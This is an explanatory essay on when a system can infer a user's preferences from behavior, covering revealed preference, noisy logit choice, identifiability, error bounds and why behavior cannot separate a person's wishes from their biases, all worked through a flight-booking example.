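# When a system can recognize a user's preference from its inputs: what a theory of necessary and sufficient conditions would need to show

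## What it means to recognize a preference from a record of behavior

Preference inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from a record of what that person has said and done. Economists studied it first, using shoppers' purchases as the record. Statisticians later studied it in car sales, travel and elections, and recommender systems and AI assistants now face it with every returning user. An assistant receives some past choices, a few messages and perhaps a correction, and has to act for the person in a situation the record does not cover. Some records contain too little information for any system to do this reliably. A theory of preference recognition would distinguish these from sufficient records by giving conditions under which a system can get the preference right and proving that no system can do so without them.

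### The terms, and one flight booking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular agent ranks X above Y. Philosophers dispute whether this ranking is a state of mind or only a pattern in choices, but the mathematics is the same either way. The ranking may depend on the situation, so someone can prefer the fast flight for a work trip and the cheap one for a holiday.

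A utility function assigns each option in the ranking a number u, so that A ranks above B exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling or cubing all of them gives an equally good utility function for the same person. Such a function exists only if the ranking is complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if they rank A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, they also rank A at least as high as C.

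Now take a user who books flights through an assistant. The user picks the flight with the lowest cost, where

cost = w × (price in hundreds of dollars) + (1 − w) × (hours).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the user considers only the price, and at w = 0 only the time. Utility is the negative of the cost. The assistant knows the formula but not w.

The user is offered flight A, at $200 and 6 hours, and flight B, at $400 and 4 hours, and takes A. The two costs are

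A: 2w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 4w

B: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

Ignoring ties, A has the lower cost only if 6 − 4w is less than 4, which means w exceeds 1/2. This one choice therefore rules out half the range of possible weights. A saves $200 but takes two hours longer, so this user values an hour at less than $100.

That inference illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The *history* is everything about the user that reaches the system as input, including choices, messages, corrections and stored memories. Here it contains one choice and the flight the user passed over, without which the assistant could infer very little from the choice. The *behavior model* is the assumed rule that gives the probability of each history for each possible preference. Here the rule is that the user always takes the flight with the lowest cost, and the conclusion about w depends entirely on it. If the user's employer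 refuses to pay for anything above $300, the same booking is no evidence about w.

The *target* is the feature of the preference that the system needs. It might be the full ranking of flights, the weight w, or only the best option for the next request, and some of these can be much harder to recognize than others. Suppose the next request offers C at $200 and 5 hours against D at $500 and 4 hours. D costs $300 more and saves one hour, and the assistant already knows that an hour is worth less than $100 to this user, so it can book C without knowing w. If the request instead offers E at $300 and 4 hours against F at $200 and 8 hours, the first choice does not determine which is better, because E is better for every w below 0.8 and F for every w above it.

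*Regret* is the value the user loses when the system does not choose the option best for that user. With w = 0.6, flight E has a cost of 3.4 and flight F a cost of 4.4. If the assistant books F, the regret is 1, in the units of the cost formula.

Researchers have tested language models on larger versions of the same booking problem. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), the preference is a list of weights on flight features such as carrier and price, and an agent has to infer the weights from the user's requests over several rounds so that it can book well from new menus. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), the assistant sees no requests, only which of three flights the user wanted in each of five rounds. It has to distinguish among 624 possible users, who differ in how strongly they want high or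 low values of departure time, duration, number of stops and price. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task and writes the utility as a weighted sum, much like the cost formula here but with four features instead of two.

### From consistent shoppers to noisy ones

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in a 1938 article. At the time, economists explained purchases by saying that people maximize their utility, but when asked what utility was, they tended to say it was whatever people maximize. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) said the theory "showed signs of degenerating into a sterile tautology". He wanted hypotheses that data on prices and quantities could refute. Econlib's biography, *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, describes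 the goal more practically as telling from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left them better off. Samuelson worked out when this was possible, an early example of the kind of condition this report discusses.

Samuelson's test needs only two shopping trips. Suppose a shopper buys basket 1 on Monday, when basket 2 would have cost less, and buys basket 2 on Tuesday, when basket 1 would have cost less. The shopper could have afforded the other basket each time, so no single ranking can have guided both purchases. The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out this pattern. Samuelson conjectured that ruling out longer cycles, such as choosing 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1, would close a remaining gap in the theory. He failed to prove it and credited Hendrik Houthakker with the proof.

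An assistant needs more than this test provides, because a shopper passes whenever at least one ranking fits the purchases, and usually many do. The flight user's choice of A is consistent with both w = 0.51 and w = 0.99, but users with those two weights would want quite different things from their next booking. A single contradiction also refutes the hypothesis, yet experimenters who offer the same person the same options twice often get two different answers.

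The later, statistical form of the theory therefore makes choice a matter of probability. R. Duncan Luce in psychology and Daniel McFadden in economics did much to establish its most common version, the logit rule. Under this rule, a person chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

When the two utilities are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half. A difference of 1 in A's favor raises it to 73 percent, a difference of 2 to 88 percent, and a difference of 4 to 98 percent. Under this rule, people make mistakes mostly when the two utilities are close.

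Under this rule, the first flight choice no longer proves that w exceeds 1/2. The difference u(A) − u(B) is 4w − 2, so a user with w = 0.75 takes A 73 percent of the time, but a user with w = 0, who cares only about speed, still takes the slow flight A 12 percent of the time. The assistant can instead apply Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each w by the probability that a user with that w would choose A, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the assistant begins with every w equally likely, the probability that w exceeds 1/2 rises from 50 percent to about 72 percent, compared with 100 percent under strict maximization.

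The logit rule also makes the scale of the utilities matter. Doubling every utility leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the person more decisive. When a difference of 1 becomes a difference of 2, the probability of choosing the preferred option rises from 73 to 88 percent. An assistant that does not know how noisy its user's choices are therefore has one more unknown to deal with. Many experiments avoid this difficulty. Tsvilodub and colleagues' simulated travelers, for instance, always choose the option with the highest utility in the standard version of the task, and make random choices only in test sets that add noise on purpose.

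### Necessary and sufficient, for whom and for what

A condition is sufficient for recognition if recognition succeeds whenever the condition holds, and necessary if recognition never succeeds without it. These definitions are too loose to prove anything about until they specify which users, systems, and histories they cover and how much error they allow.

The error is easiest to see in the flight example. If the user never chooses wrongly, an assistant that has seen them choose A over B can guess w = 0.75 and be wrong by at most 0.25, because the true value lies between 0.5 and 1. The observation is therefore sufficient for recognizing w to within 0.25, but not to within 0.1. It is not necessary for recognizing w to within 0.25, since the user could instead have typed that an hour is worth less than $100.

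To be useful, a guarantee must be that a single system gets w right for every user in a stated class. It is true but worthless to say that for every user there is a system that gets w right, because a program that ignores its input and prints 0.7 does so for the user with w = 0.7. The strength of the guarantee depends on the class. A guarantee for users who follow the cost formula exactly does not extend to a user who refuses to fly before eight in the morning.

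To show that a condition is sufficient, a theorist needs only one system that succeeds under it, even if that system does an exact calculation that requires too much computation for any product. Showing that the condition is necessary is harder, because the theorist must prove that no possible system succeeds without it. A proof that recognition is impossible therefore applies to every language model, present or future, but a proof that it is possible leaves open whether a particular model can do what the exact calculation does.

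A theorist can require success on every history only if users never err. Under the logit rule, any w can produce any finite sequence of choices, if only with a tiny probability, and a sufficiently unlucky history will mislead even the best system. A guarantee therefore has to allow some probability of failure. It has roughly this form: for every w in the class, if a user with weight w makes n choices from the given menus, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system's estimate lies within ε of w. The condition itself is on the menus and n. A theorist who cares more about bookings than weights can replace the distance from w with the regret on the next request, and will often get a different theorem. For example, an assistant that cannot tell whether w is 0.6 or 0.9 can still choose between C and D above with zero regret.

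### Three questions in one word

When people ask whether a system recognized a preference, they may want to know whether the history contained the information, whether the system extracted it, or whether the system used it properly. A theory can answer any one of these questions without answering the other two.

Whether the history contains the information needed to recognize a preference depends only on the history and the behavior model. If two users with different preferences would have produced the same records with the same probabilities, no system can tell them apart from those records. This is true of strictly maximizing users with w = 0.6 and w = 0.9 after the first flight choice. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) gives a small practical example. Its software used people's behavior in earlier sessions to build profiles of how they liked to be consulted. The three participants largely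 agreed with their profiles, but their explanations also revealed preferences that the behavior alone had not captured. If the clicks held no trace of those preferences, a better algorithm could not have inferred them, though a sentence from the user could have revealed them.

Extraction is recognition in the strict sense, in which the system forms a correct representation of the target from the history. Qiu and colleagues measured how far language models fall short at this by comparing them with a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. After five rounds, the program chose the user's preferred flight in 81 percent of new menus, which the researchers treat as the best any system could do. If so, the program missed the other 19 percent because five choices don't fully determine the user's preferences. Given the same choices, eight language models released in 2024 and early 2025 scored between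 37 and 58 percent, where guessing would score 33, so they made little use of the information available.

A correct recommendation does not prove extraction, though. Without special training, models often default to simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*. That rule recommends flight A, which the user in the example does take, but it would also recommend A to someone with w = 0.1.

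Proper use, or application, means letting a recognized preference shape a response where the situation calls for it. A system can recognize a preference and still fail to do this. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on conversations in which an earlier preference had become doubtful, so a good assistant would check or ask before acting on it. When choosing among four candidate replies, the models picked a suitable one 82 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. When they had to write the reply themselves, only 37 percent of their replies were suitable. The test measured whether models recognized a fitting way to respond, which is not quite the same as recognizing the preference itself, but the gap between the two scores is hard to explain by missing information.

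A single accuracy score, such as the 37 to 58 percent that Qiu and colleagues report, mixes extracting a preference with using it. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to separate the two by reading a model's internal states. They compared two copies of the same language model, one further trained on the ideal Bayesian program's recommendations and the other on the flights that users actually wanted. The second copy gave worse recommendations, but its internal states contained more information about the user than its recommendations used. Part of its apparent failure to recognize the preference was therefore a failure to act on it.

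## When two different preferences leave the same record

A strictly maximizing user who took flight A over B showed only that w exceeds 1/2. The same user's next request offers G at $500 and 4 hours against H at $200 and 8 hours, and this time the user pays for the fast flight. The two costs are

G: 5w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + w

H: 2w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 6w

G has the lower cost only if 7w is less than 4, so w is below 4/7. Together, the two choices put w between 1/2 and 4/7 (about 0.57). G costs $300 more than H and saves four hours, so this user values an hour at more than $75. The choice of A had already shown that the user values an hour at less than $100.

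Ignoring ties, the two menus sort all possible users into three groups:

| Weight w | A or B | G or H | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | B | G | above $100 |
| 1/2 to 4/7 | A | G | $75 to $100 |
| above 4/7 | A | H | below $75 |

An assistant could repeat these two menus forever without telling apart two users in the same row. A user who took B and H would fit no row, so the assistant would have to conclude that the cost formula or the assumption of error-free choice was wrong.

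### The general condition

Let θ be a candidate explanation of the record. In the flight example, θ is a weight. In general, it may be a preference paired with a behavior model, because a bias can make a person with one preference act like a person with another. Each candidate gives every possible history h a probability P_θ(h). Two candidates are *observationally equivalent* if each history has the same probability under both, as it does for w = 0.51 and w = 0.56 with the two menus above. The target is some function g(θ), such as the weight itself or the better of two flights.

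Two candidates are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to every history. The target is *identified* if and only if observationally equivalent candidates always agree on it.

This condition holds exactly when some rule T could compute the target from the true probabilities of all histories. Suppose first that such a rule exists, so that T(P_θ) = g(θ) for every candidate. If two candidates have the same probabilities, T returns the same answer for both. That answer is correct for both, so they agree on the target. Now suppose that the target is identified. For each distribution P that some candidate produces, all the candidates that produce it agree on the target. Let T(P) be the value they share. Then T is correct for every candidate. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, prove a version of this result and point out that it guarantees little,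 since the proof gives no practical way to calculate T.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" in 1949 to distinguish errors caused by having too few observations from limits that remain even with infinitely many, according to *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020). The paper states the condition for identifiability in a very general form, and the whole proof reads: "This is a restatement of the definition." The condition applies to every inference problem but doesn't directly help solve any, because to apply it a designer would have to compare every pair of candidate preferences across every possible history. A useful theory has to start from something a designer can inspect, such as the list of menus, and prove that the condition follows.

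*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) studies a person who repeatedly chooses between two options, and gives conditions under which any two different preferences lead to different behavior on at least one menu. The options on offer must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and any two options that appear in the experiment must at some point appear together. Preferences must also be locally strict, meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y, some option very near x is strictly better than some option very near y. This excludes a person who is indifferent among all options, since that person could have produced any record.

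Every flight user with a weight between 0 and 1 has a locally strict preference, because they always prefer a flight that is a few dollars cheaper and a few minutes shorter. A designer can therefore check the menus without comparing weights.

### What follows when the condition fails

Two strictly maximizing users, one with w = 0.51 and one with w = 0.56, both fall in the middle row of the table, so they leave the same record. But they would choose differently if the next request were whether to pay $85 to save an hour. The first user values an hour at about $96 and would pay, while the second values it at about $79 and would not.

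Any system that reads that record recommends paying with some probability p. Its recommendation is wrong with probability p for the user with w = 0.56 and with probability 1 − p for the user with w = 0.51. These error rates add to 1, so at least one is one half or more.

The general proof is the same. If two candidates are observationally equivalent but differ on the target, any procedure names the correct value for θ₁ with the same probability p whichever candidate is true. Its error rate is 1 − p under θ₁ and at least p under θ₂, so every procedure errs at least half the time on one of the two. Choosing between the two values by coin flip achieves this bound. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the history, so it holds even for a thousand bookings from the same menus.

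A system can still score better than this on average. If nine in ten users who leave this record have w = 0.51, a system that always recommends paying will be right 90 percent of the time. But it will be wrong about every user with w = 0.56, and an average score would not show this.

A system also cannot recover a lost distinction by processing the record more cleverly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies how a system can infer a numerical goal from demonstrations or comparisons, and shows that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself. Summaries can therefore permanently remove information from an assistant's memory. If the assistant condenses the two bookings into a note that the user balances price against speed, it discards the limits 1/2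 and 4/7 and cannot recover them from the note.

### When the records overlap

Users who sometimes choose wrongly seldom leave exactly the same distribution of histories. More often their distributions overlap, and what matters is by how much. The usual measure is the total variation distance,

TV = ½ × the sum over all histories h of |P₁(h) − P₂(h)|.

It is 0 when the two candidates give every history the same probability, and 1 when no history is possible under both. If the candidates have equal prior odds, the lowest average error that any system can achieve in telling them apart is

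(1 − TV) / 2.

The proof takes one history h at a time. When the system sees h, it names one candidate and rejects the other, and the rejected candidate adds half its probability of producing h to the average error. The system minimizes this error by rejecting the candidate less likely to produce h, which adds half the smaller probability. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference. Over all histories, the half-sums add up to 1 and the half-differences add up to TV, so the minimum average error is (1 − TV)/2. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives this formula as the simplest case of an inequality named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam. At TV = 0 the formula gives one half, which matches the bound for identical records.

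Suppose the user follows the logit rule and w is either 0.75 or 0.25. When the menu is A and B, the utility of A is 1 higher than that of B under one weight and 1 lower under the other, so the user chooses A with probability 73 percent or 27 percent. After one choice, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.46, and the lowest possible error in identifying the weight is about 27 percent.

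With more choices from this menu, the best procedure is to go with the majority. A second choice doesn't help, because it either agrees with the first or cancels it out, so the error rate stays at 27 percent. A third choice lowers it to 18 percent. With five choices, the procedure fails when three or more of them went against the user's preference, which happens about 12 percent of the time. Getting the error rate below 5 percent takes eleven choices.

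The formula also limits how well a system can estimate a weight, not just how well it can choose between two. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) describes the standard argument. If two weights are more than 2ε apart, no estimate can be within ε of both, so a system whose estimates were reliably within ε of the truth could also tell the two weights apart. A system can therefore guarantee an estimate within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ only if TV is at least 1 − 2δ for every such pair.

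A designer can calculate this necessary condition, unlike the general one. If an assistant has only the A and B menu and must estimate w within 0.2, 95 percent of the time, TV for the weights 0.25 and 0.75 must be at least 0.9, which requires at least eleven choices. Eleven may be too few, because other pairs of weights are closer together and harder to tell apart.

### Identified, but not reliably learned

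If the two weights are closer, at 0.525 and 0.475, the utility difference is only 0.1 in either direction, and the user takes the preferred flight 52.5 percent of the time. Some histories still have different probabilities under the two weights, so the user's weight is identified. But the lowest possible error after one choice is 47.5 percent. Bringing it below 5 percent takes roughly 1,100 choices, and few people book that many flights in a lifetime.

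A tenfold smaller difference thus requires about a hundred times as many choices. Chambers and colleagues prove an upper bound of similar form for noisy choosers. Their estimator picks the preference that contradicts the fewest observed choices, and the number of choices it needs grows at most in proportion to 1/r². The quantity r measures how much more often a user's choices agree with the true preference than with any preference a given distance away from it. The result assumes that the class of candidate preferences is not too rich. Its only assumption about errors is that the user is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one.

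Without such restrictions, a target can be identified even though no finite number of choices is enough to learn it. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018), an earlier version of the same work, gives an example that can be put in terms of money. A user prefers more money to less, and an experimenter offers pairs of amounts strictly between $0 and $1. After any finite number of choices, there is a smallest amount offered so far, perhaps one cent. A preference that ranks $0 above everything, falls steeply up to one cent and then rises again fits every choice on record, yet it ranks $0 above $1. The infinite record would exclude this preference, given that preferences are continuous, because amounts arbitrarily close to $0 would all rank below amounts close to $1.

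Maclaren and Nicholson trace this kind of failure to the rule T from the general condition. T computes the target correctly from exact probabilities, but it may be discontinuous, so a tiny error in the probabilities can produce a large error in the target. Real data always contain such errors. They therefore distinguish "identified" from "can be estimated", although much of the literature on causal inference treats the two as synonyms.

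The later paper by Chambers and colleagues avoids the problem by requiring that the set of candidate preferences be closed, meaning that if a sequence of candidates converges, its limit is also a candidate. The preferences of flight users with weights from 0 to 1 form such a set. If one of these users chose without error from a sufficiently varied series of menus, the assistant could pick any weight that fit the record so far, and its picks would approach the true weight. If a system assumes nothing about the shape of preferences, its picks are not guaranteed to approach the true preference.

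### Ambiguity that further choices cannot remove

A user's errors can also help the assistant infer a preference. A strict maximizer who sees A and B a thousand times takes A every time, and the assistant still knows only that w exceeds 1/2. How often a logit user takes A depends on the size of the utility difference, 4w − 2, so with enough repetitions the assistant can work out w exactly. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sequences of actions, showing that noisy comparisons between them leave less ambiguity than error-free ones. They warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Relying on it for a real person would be unwise, because a real person's mistakes need not follow the logit formula.

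The calculation also assumes that the assistant knows how noisy the user's choices are. If it does not, the logit rule needs another parameter, β, which represents decisiveness and multiplies the utility difference. Adding 10 to every utility leaves the differences unchanged, and doubling every utility while halving β leaves the product of β and each difference unchanged. Because neither change affects the ranking or the choice probabilities, no menu could reveal it, and it does not matter. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this representational unidentifiability and distinguish it from experimental unidentifiability, which observing more behavior can remove.

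Different values of w and β can produce the same choices between A and B. A user with w = 0.75 and β = 1 takes A 73 percent of the time, and so does a user with w = 0.625 and β = 2. Their preferences still differ, since an hour is worth about $33 to one and $60 to the other. This is not just a change of units, because the cost formula fixes the units by making the two weights add up to 1. An assistant that saw only choices between A and B could not tell the users apart, but it could if it also saw choices between G and H, where the first user takes G 22 percent of the time and the second takes it 32 percent of the time.

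### How the target changes the answer

A strict maximizer's choices of A and then G do not identify the weight or the full ranking of flights, because some users with weights in the remaining range would pay $85 to save an hour and others would not. The choices do settle other targets, such as whether to book flight E or F. The choice of A alone left that open, but the choice of G leaves only weights below 0.8, and E is better for all of them.

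The same thing happens outside the study of preferences. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) examines whether data collected under one observation schedule determine the value of another. Many statistical models may fit the data equally well and still all assign the alternative schedule the same value, so the data can identify that value without identifying the model.

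When a target is not identified, the set of values that remain possible may still be informative. For w, this *identified set* runs from 1/2 to 4/7, one fourteenth of the original range, so a guess at its midpoint is off by less than 0.04. In partial identification, an approach developed by the economist Charles Manski, the analyst reports every answer that the data and the stated assumptions allow, rather than adding assumptions until only one remains. Whether the set is small enough to act on depends on the decision.

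Basse and Bojinov illustrate the method with missing data, and their example also applies to an assistant that sees only some of a user's bookings. Suppose 80 percent of the bookings pass through the assistant, and the user takes the cheaper flight in 70 percent of those. The assistant has no data on the rest. The user's overall share of cheaper flights could then be anywhere from 56 percent, if they never take the cheaper flight when booking elsewhere, to 76 percent, if they always do. This range is the identified set, and more bookings would not narrow it if the assistant still saw only 80 percent of them.

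Assuming that the unseen bookings resemble the seen ones would fix the share at exactly 70 percent. Basse and Bojinov distinguish assumptions that some possible observation would contradict from assumptions that none could. This one is untestable, because whatever the assistant sees, the unseen bookings might match it. They might also be the trips on which an employer pays and the user always takes the fast flight.

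## How preferences are assumed to produce behavior

The choices of A and G put the flight user's weight between 1/2 and 4/7 only if the user picks the flight with the lowest cost. That rule is a behavior model, and every calculation so far has assumed one. A designer can't learn both the preference and the behavior model from the record of choices, however long it is, because someone with a different preference and a different way of acting on it could have made all the same choices.

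### Three travelers with the same bookings

Three hypothetical travelers would choose the same flight from any menu. The thrifty traveler wants a low cost and picks the flight with the lowest. The self-defeating traveler enjoys long, expensive flights but always picks the flight they like least. The indifferent traveler doesn't care about flights and follows a habit that happens to select the lowest cost. All three take A over B and G over H.

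Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that such rival explanations always exist. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation much as a utility function does, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behavior. The planner contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases, so it serves as the behavior model. They assume the most favorable data possible, where the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behavior.

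The self-defeating traveler comes from a different construction. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behavior as p applied to R, because the minus signs cancel. A person who rationally pursues R therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always acts to get as little of it as possible.

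An assistant that cannot tell these people apart may book the wrong flight. For a traveler with w = 0.55, flight E has a cost 1.25 lower than flight F. If the assistant books E, the thrifty traveler has no regret and the self-defeating traveler has a regret of 1.25. Booking F reverses this. A coin flip gives both an expected regret of 0.625, and no other policy has a better worst case. This is the two-candidate bound expressed as regret. Armstrong and Mindermann get the same fraction in the general case from a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the assistant does, it incurs at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function.

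Typed messages don't solve the problem, because typing is behavior too. A self-defeating traveler would also type "I like cheap flights."

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more ordinary example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have judged her chances from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and have judged from his confidence that he had the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, yet under both explanations Alice acts sensibly given what she believes. An observer who doesn't know how she forms her beliefs cannot tell from the call what she wants.

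All three travelers will book the same flight tomorrow, so an assistant can predict and imitate its user's choice without knowing which explanation is correct. But it needs to know this if it tries to do better than the user would have done alone, for instance by correcting what looks like a mistake.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Scientists usually dismiss contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach using Kolmogorov complexity, the most general measure of simplicity they know. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

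If a planner and a reward function together explain a person's behavior, running the planner on the reward function computes that behavior. The explanation therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behavior. The indifferent explanation comes very close to this minimum, because it consists of that program plus an instruction to ignore the reward. Another explanation that comes equally close assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person in fact does and 0 to anything else, and assumes that the person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which means they never make a mistake. The self-defeating explanation is longer than these two, but it is only a couple of minus signs longer than the true one, so a preference for simplicity cannot separate a person's wishes from their opposite.

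A realistic explanation has to describe how far a person's behavior departs from their preferences. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would need the size of this bias for every kind of product, along with the sizes of many other biases. These details would make the explanation longer, so a search for the shortest program would not select it.

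The paper argues for this last step but calls it a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a "reasonable" explanation of human behavior. The proofs about the other explanations also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the true explanation has the code "0". Within those limits, counting running time as well as length doesn't change the conclusion. Neither does requiring only the planner or only the reward function to be simple, because each contrived explanation has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude the contrived explanations, but not a mixture that treats the person as indifferent in some situations and infallible in the rest.

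A designer can simply assume that users are neither self-defeating nor indifferent. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend something like this, and they argue that it has to be assumed because observation cannot establish it. They call such premises about rewards or planners *normative assumptions*, and compare the situation to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

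### What people assume about one another

People constantly infer each other's preferences and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, and they leave the search for a minimal set to later work. One possibility they sketch is to examine a person's internal workings. If Alice ran on software and were playing cards against Bob, one could check whether the program estimates her chances of winning from her cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the variable named "cards" represents the cards, and the variables in a human brain aren't labeled.

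The philosopher David Lewis proposed a fuller list of six assumptions in "Radical Interpretation" (1974), as constraints on a good interpretation of a person. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. The rationalization principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. The principle of charity requires the interpreter to credit Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, roughly those the interpreter would have in Karl's place. The remaining constraints mostly concern language and tie what Karl says to what he believes.

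The rationalization principle excludes the indifferent traveler, who has no reason to book A, and the self-defeating traveler, who has a reason not to. It doesn't exclude a traveler who enjoys high fares and wrongly believes that A is the expensive flight, since booking A makes sense given that belief. Charity excludes this traveler, both because few people enjoy high fares and because anyone who has seen the price on the screen ought to know that A isn't the expensive flight. The same reasoning counts less heavily against the love-struck Alice, because more people want to let someone win than want to overpay.

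Lewis's interpreter knows far more than an assistant does, including the state of Karl's brain. Lewis thought that if two substantially different interpretations ever satisfied all the constraints perfectly, a constraint must still be missing. Armstrong and Mindermann don't contradict him, since their theorem concerns an interpreter with no such constraints. A designer adopting Lewis's list would have to turn it into numbers, for example by deciding how odd a desire must be before a mistaken belief becomes the better explanation. Charity can also lead an assistant to misread unusual users. An assistant that expects everyone to dislike long layovers will treat a traveler who enjoys them as someone who keeps making mistakes.

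### Users who misperceive outcomes

Charity assumes that people learn roughly the right things from their experience. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study what an observer can infer when people don't.

Suppose a user who cares only about punctuality chooses repeatedly between two airlines. X is on time for 80 percent of its flights and Y for 40 percent, but the user doesn't know this and has to learn it by flying. The user's memory of each flight is unreliable. An on-time flight registers as on time with probability u, and a late flight registers as on time with probability v. An airline whose true on-time rate is μ therefore appears to the user to have the rate

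ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

An accurate user has u = 1 and v = 0. For other users the apparent rates differ from the true ones:

| Perception (u, v) | Apparent rate of X | Apparent rate of Y | Airline the user comes to favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.40 | X |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.76 | 0.48 | X |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.34 | 0.62 | Y |

Biechy and colleagues prove that a user with distorted perception chooses exactly like an accurate user in a world where the apparent on-time rates are the true ones. In their model, users start with a belief about each airline, update it by Bayes' rule, and choose by Thompson sampling, which means they draw an on-time rate for each airline at random from their current beliefs and book the airline with the higher draw. If the two users remember the same sequence of outcomes, they hold the same beliefs, so they choose each airline with the same probability. For any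 given airline, they also have the same chance of remembering the next flight as on time. Their remembered histories therefore have the same distribution after every flight, and so do their choices.

An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two users apart, no matter how many choices they see. In simulations, several classifiers given as many as 800 choices per user all scored within half a percentage point of 50 percent, as the proof implies.

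Whether this matters depends on the target. Subtracting one airline's apparent rate from the other's gives

ν(X) − ν(Y) = (u − v)(μ(X) − μ(Y)).

The distortion shrinks the difference between the airlines, but it reverses their order only if v is greater than u, which means that the user remembers late flights as on time more often than they remember on-time flights as on time. A designer who assumes this never happens can conclude that the airline the user eventually settles on is the better one for them, even though the user's bias is still not identified.

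This assumption is weaker than accurate perception, but it covers only users who treat all airlines alike. Suppose a user remembers X correctly but excuses seven in ten of Y's delays. Y's apparent on-time rate is then 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.82, slightly above X's 0.80, although u is greater than v for both airlines.

The result also requires an observer that doesn't know the true rates. A travel assistant can look up punctuality records, so if its user settles on Y, it can rule out that the user cares only about punctuality and perceives it accurately. The user might still misremember delays or like Y's seats.

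### Testing a user with staged failures

Biechy and colleagues go on to show that an observer can sometimes detect confirmation bias by interfering. In this bias, the distortion grows with the user's confidence. A user who already trusts an airline explains away its delays, becomes more confident, and explains away the next delay even more readily. They prove that such a user has a nonzero probability of getting stuck with an inferior option forever if the user's initial beliefs about the alternatives are not too favorable. In one of their simulations, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices.

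The observer can test for confirmation bias by making the trusted option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user loses confidence in the option and stops choosing it, while a user with strong confirmation bias gives the failures little weight and keeps choosing it. If the user is confident enough at the start, a finite number of staged failures lets the observer classify the user from their next choice with an arbitrarily low error rate.

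In the simulations, users initially expected the tested option to succeed about 83 percent of the time. After 16 staged failures, an unbiased user's estimate fell to about 23 percent, and the total variation distance between biased and unbiased users reached 0.9. A gentler version of the test, which caused a failure only when users picked the option of their own accord, took 27 rounds but gave unbiased users about 10 failures on average instead of 16. Both tests took far fewer rounds than the 260 that the theorem guarantees to be enough.

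The simulated bias was very strong, though. With the reported settings, a biased user at the starting level of confidence would recognize about one in 3,600 failures as a failure. The test still worked for a range of weaker biases, but the weaker the bias, the more alike biased and unbiased users behave. Language models given logs of such tests scored up to 0.92 on a measure of how well they ranked biased users above unbiased ones, where chance is 0.5. They were less accurate at classifying each user as biased or unbiased.

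The test can also fail completely. Suppose a user in the punctuality example recognizes every delay but forgets half of the on-time arrivals, so that v = 0 and u = 0.5. This user and an accurate one both register a staged delay as a delay. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can't use any schedule of staged failures to distinguish this user from the accurate user with the matching apparent rates. If v is 0.2, staged failures help in principle, because the biased user remembers a fifth of them as successes, but they don't calculate how many would be needed. They also leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching. Their proofs that watching fails and that intervening works therefore apply to different biases.

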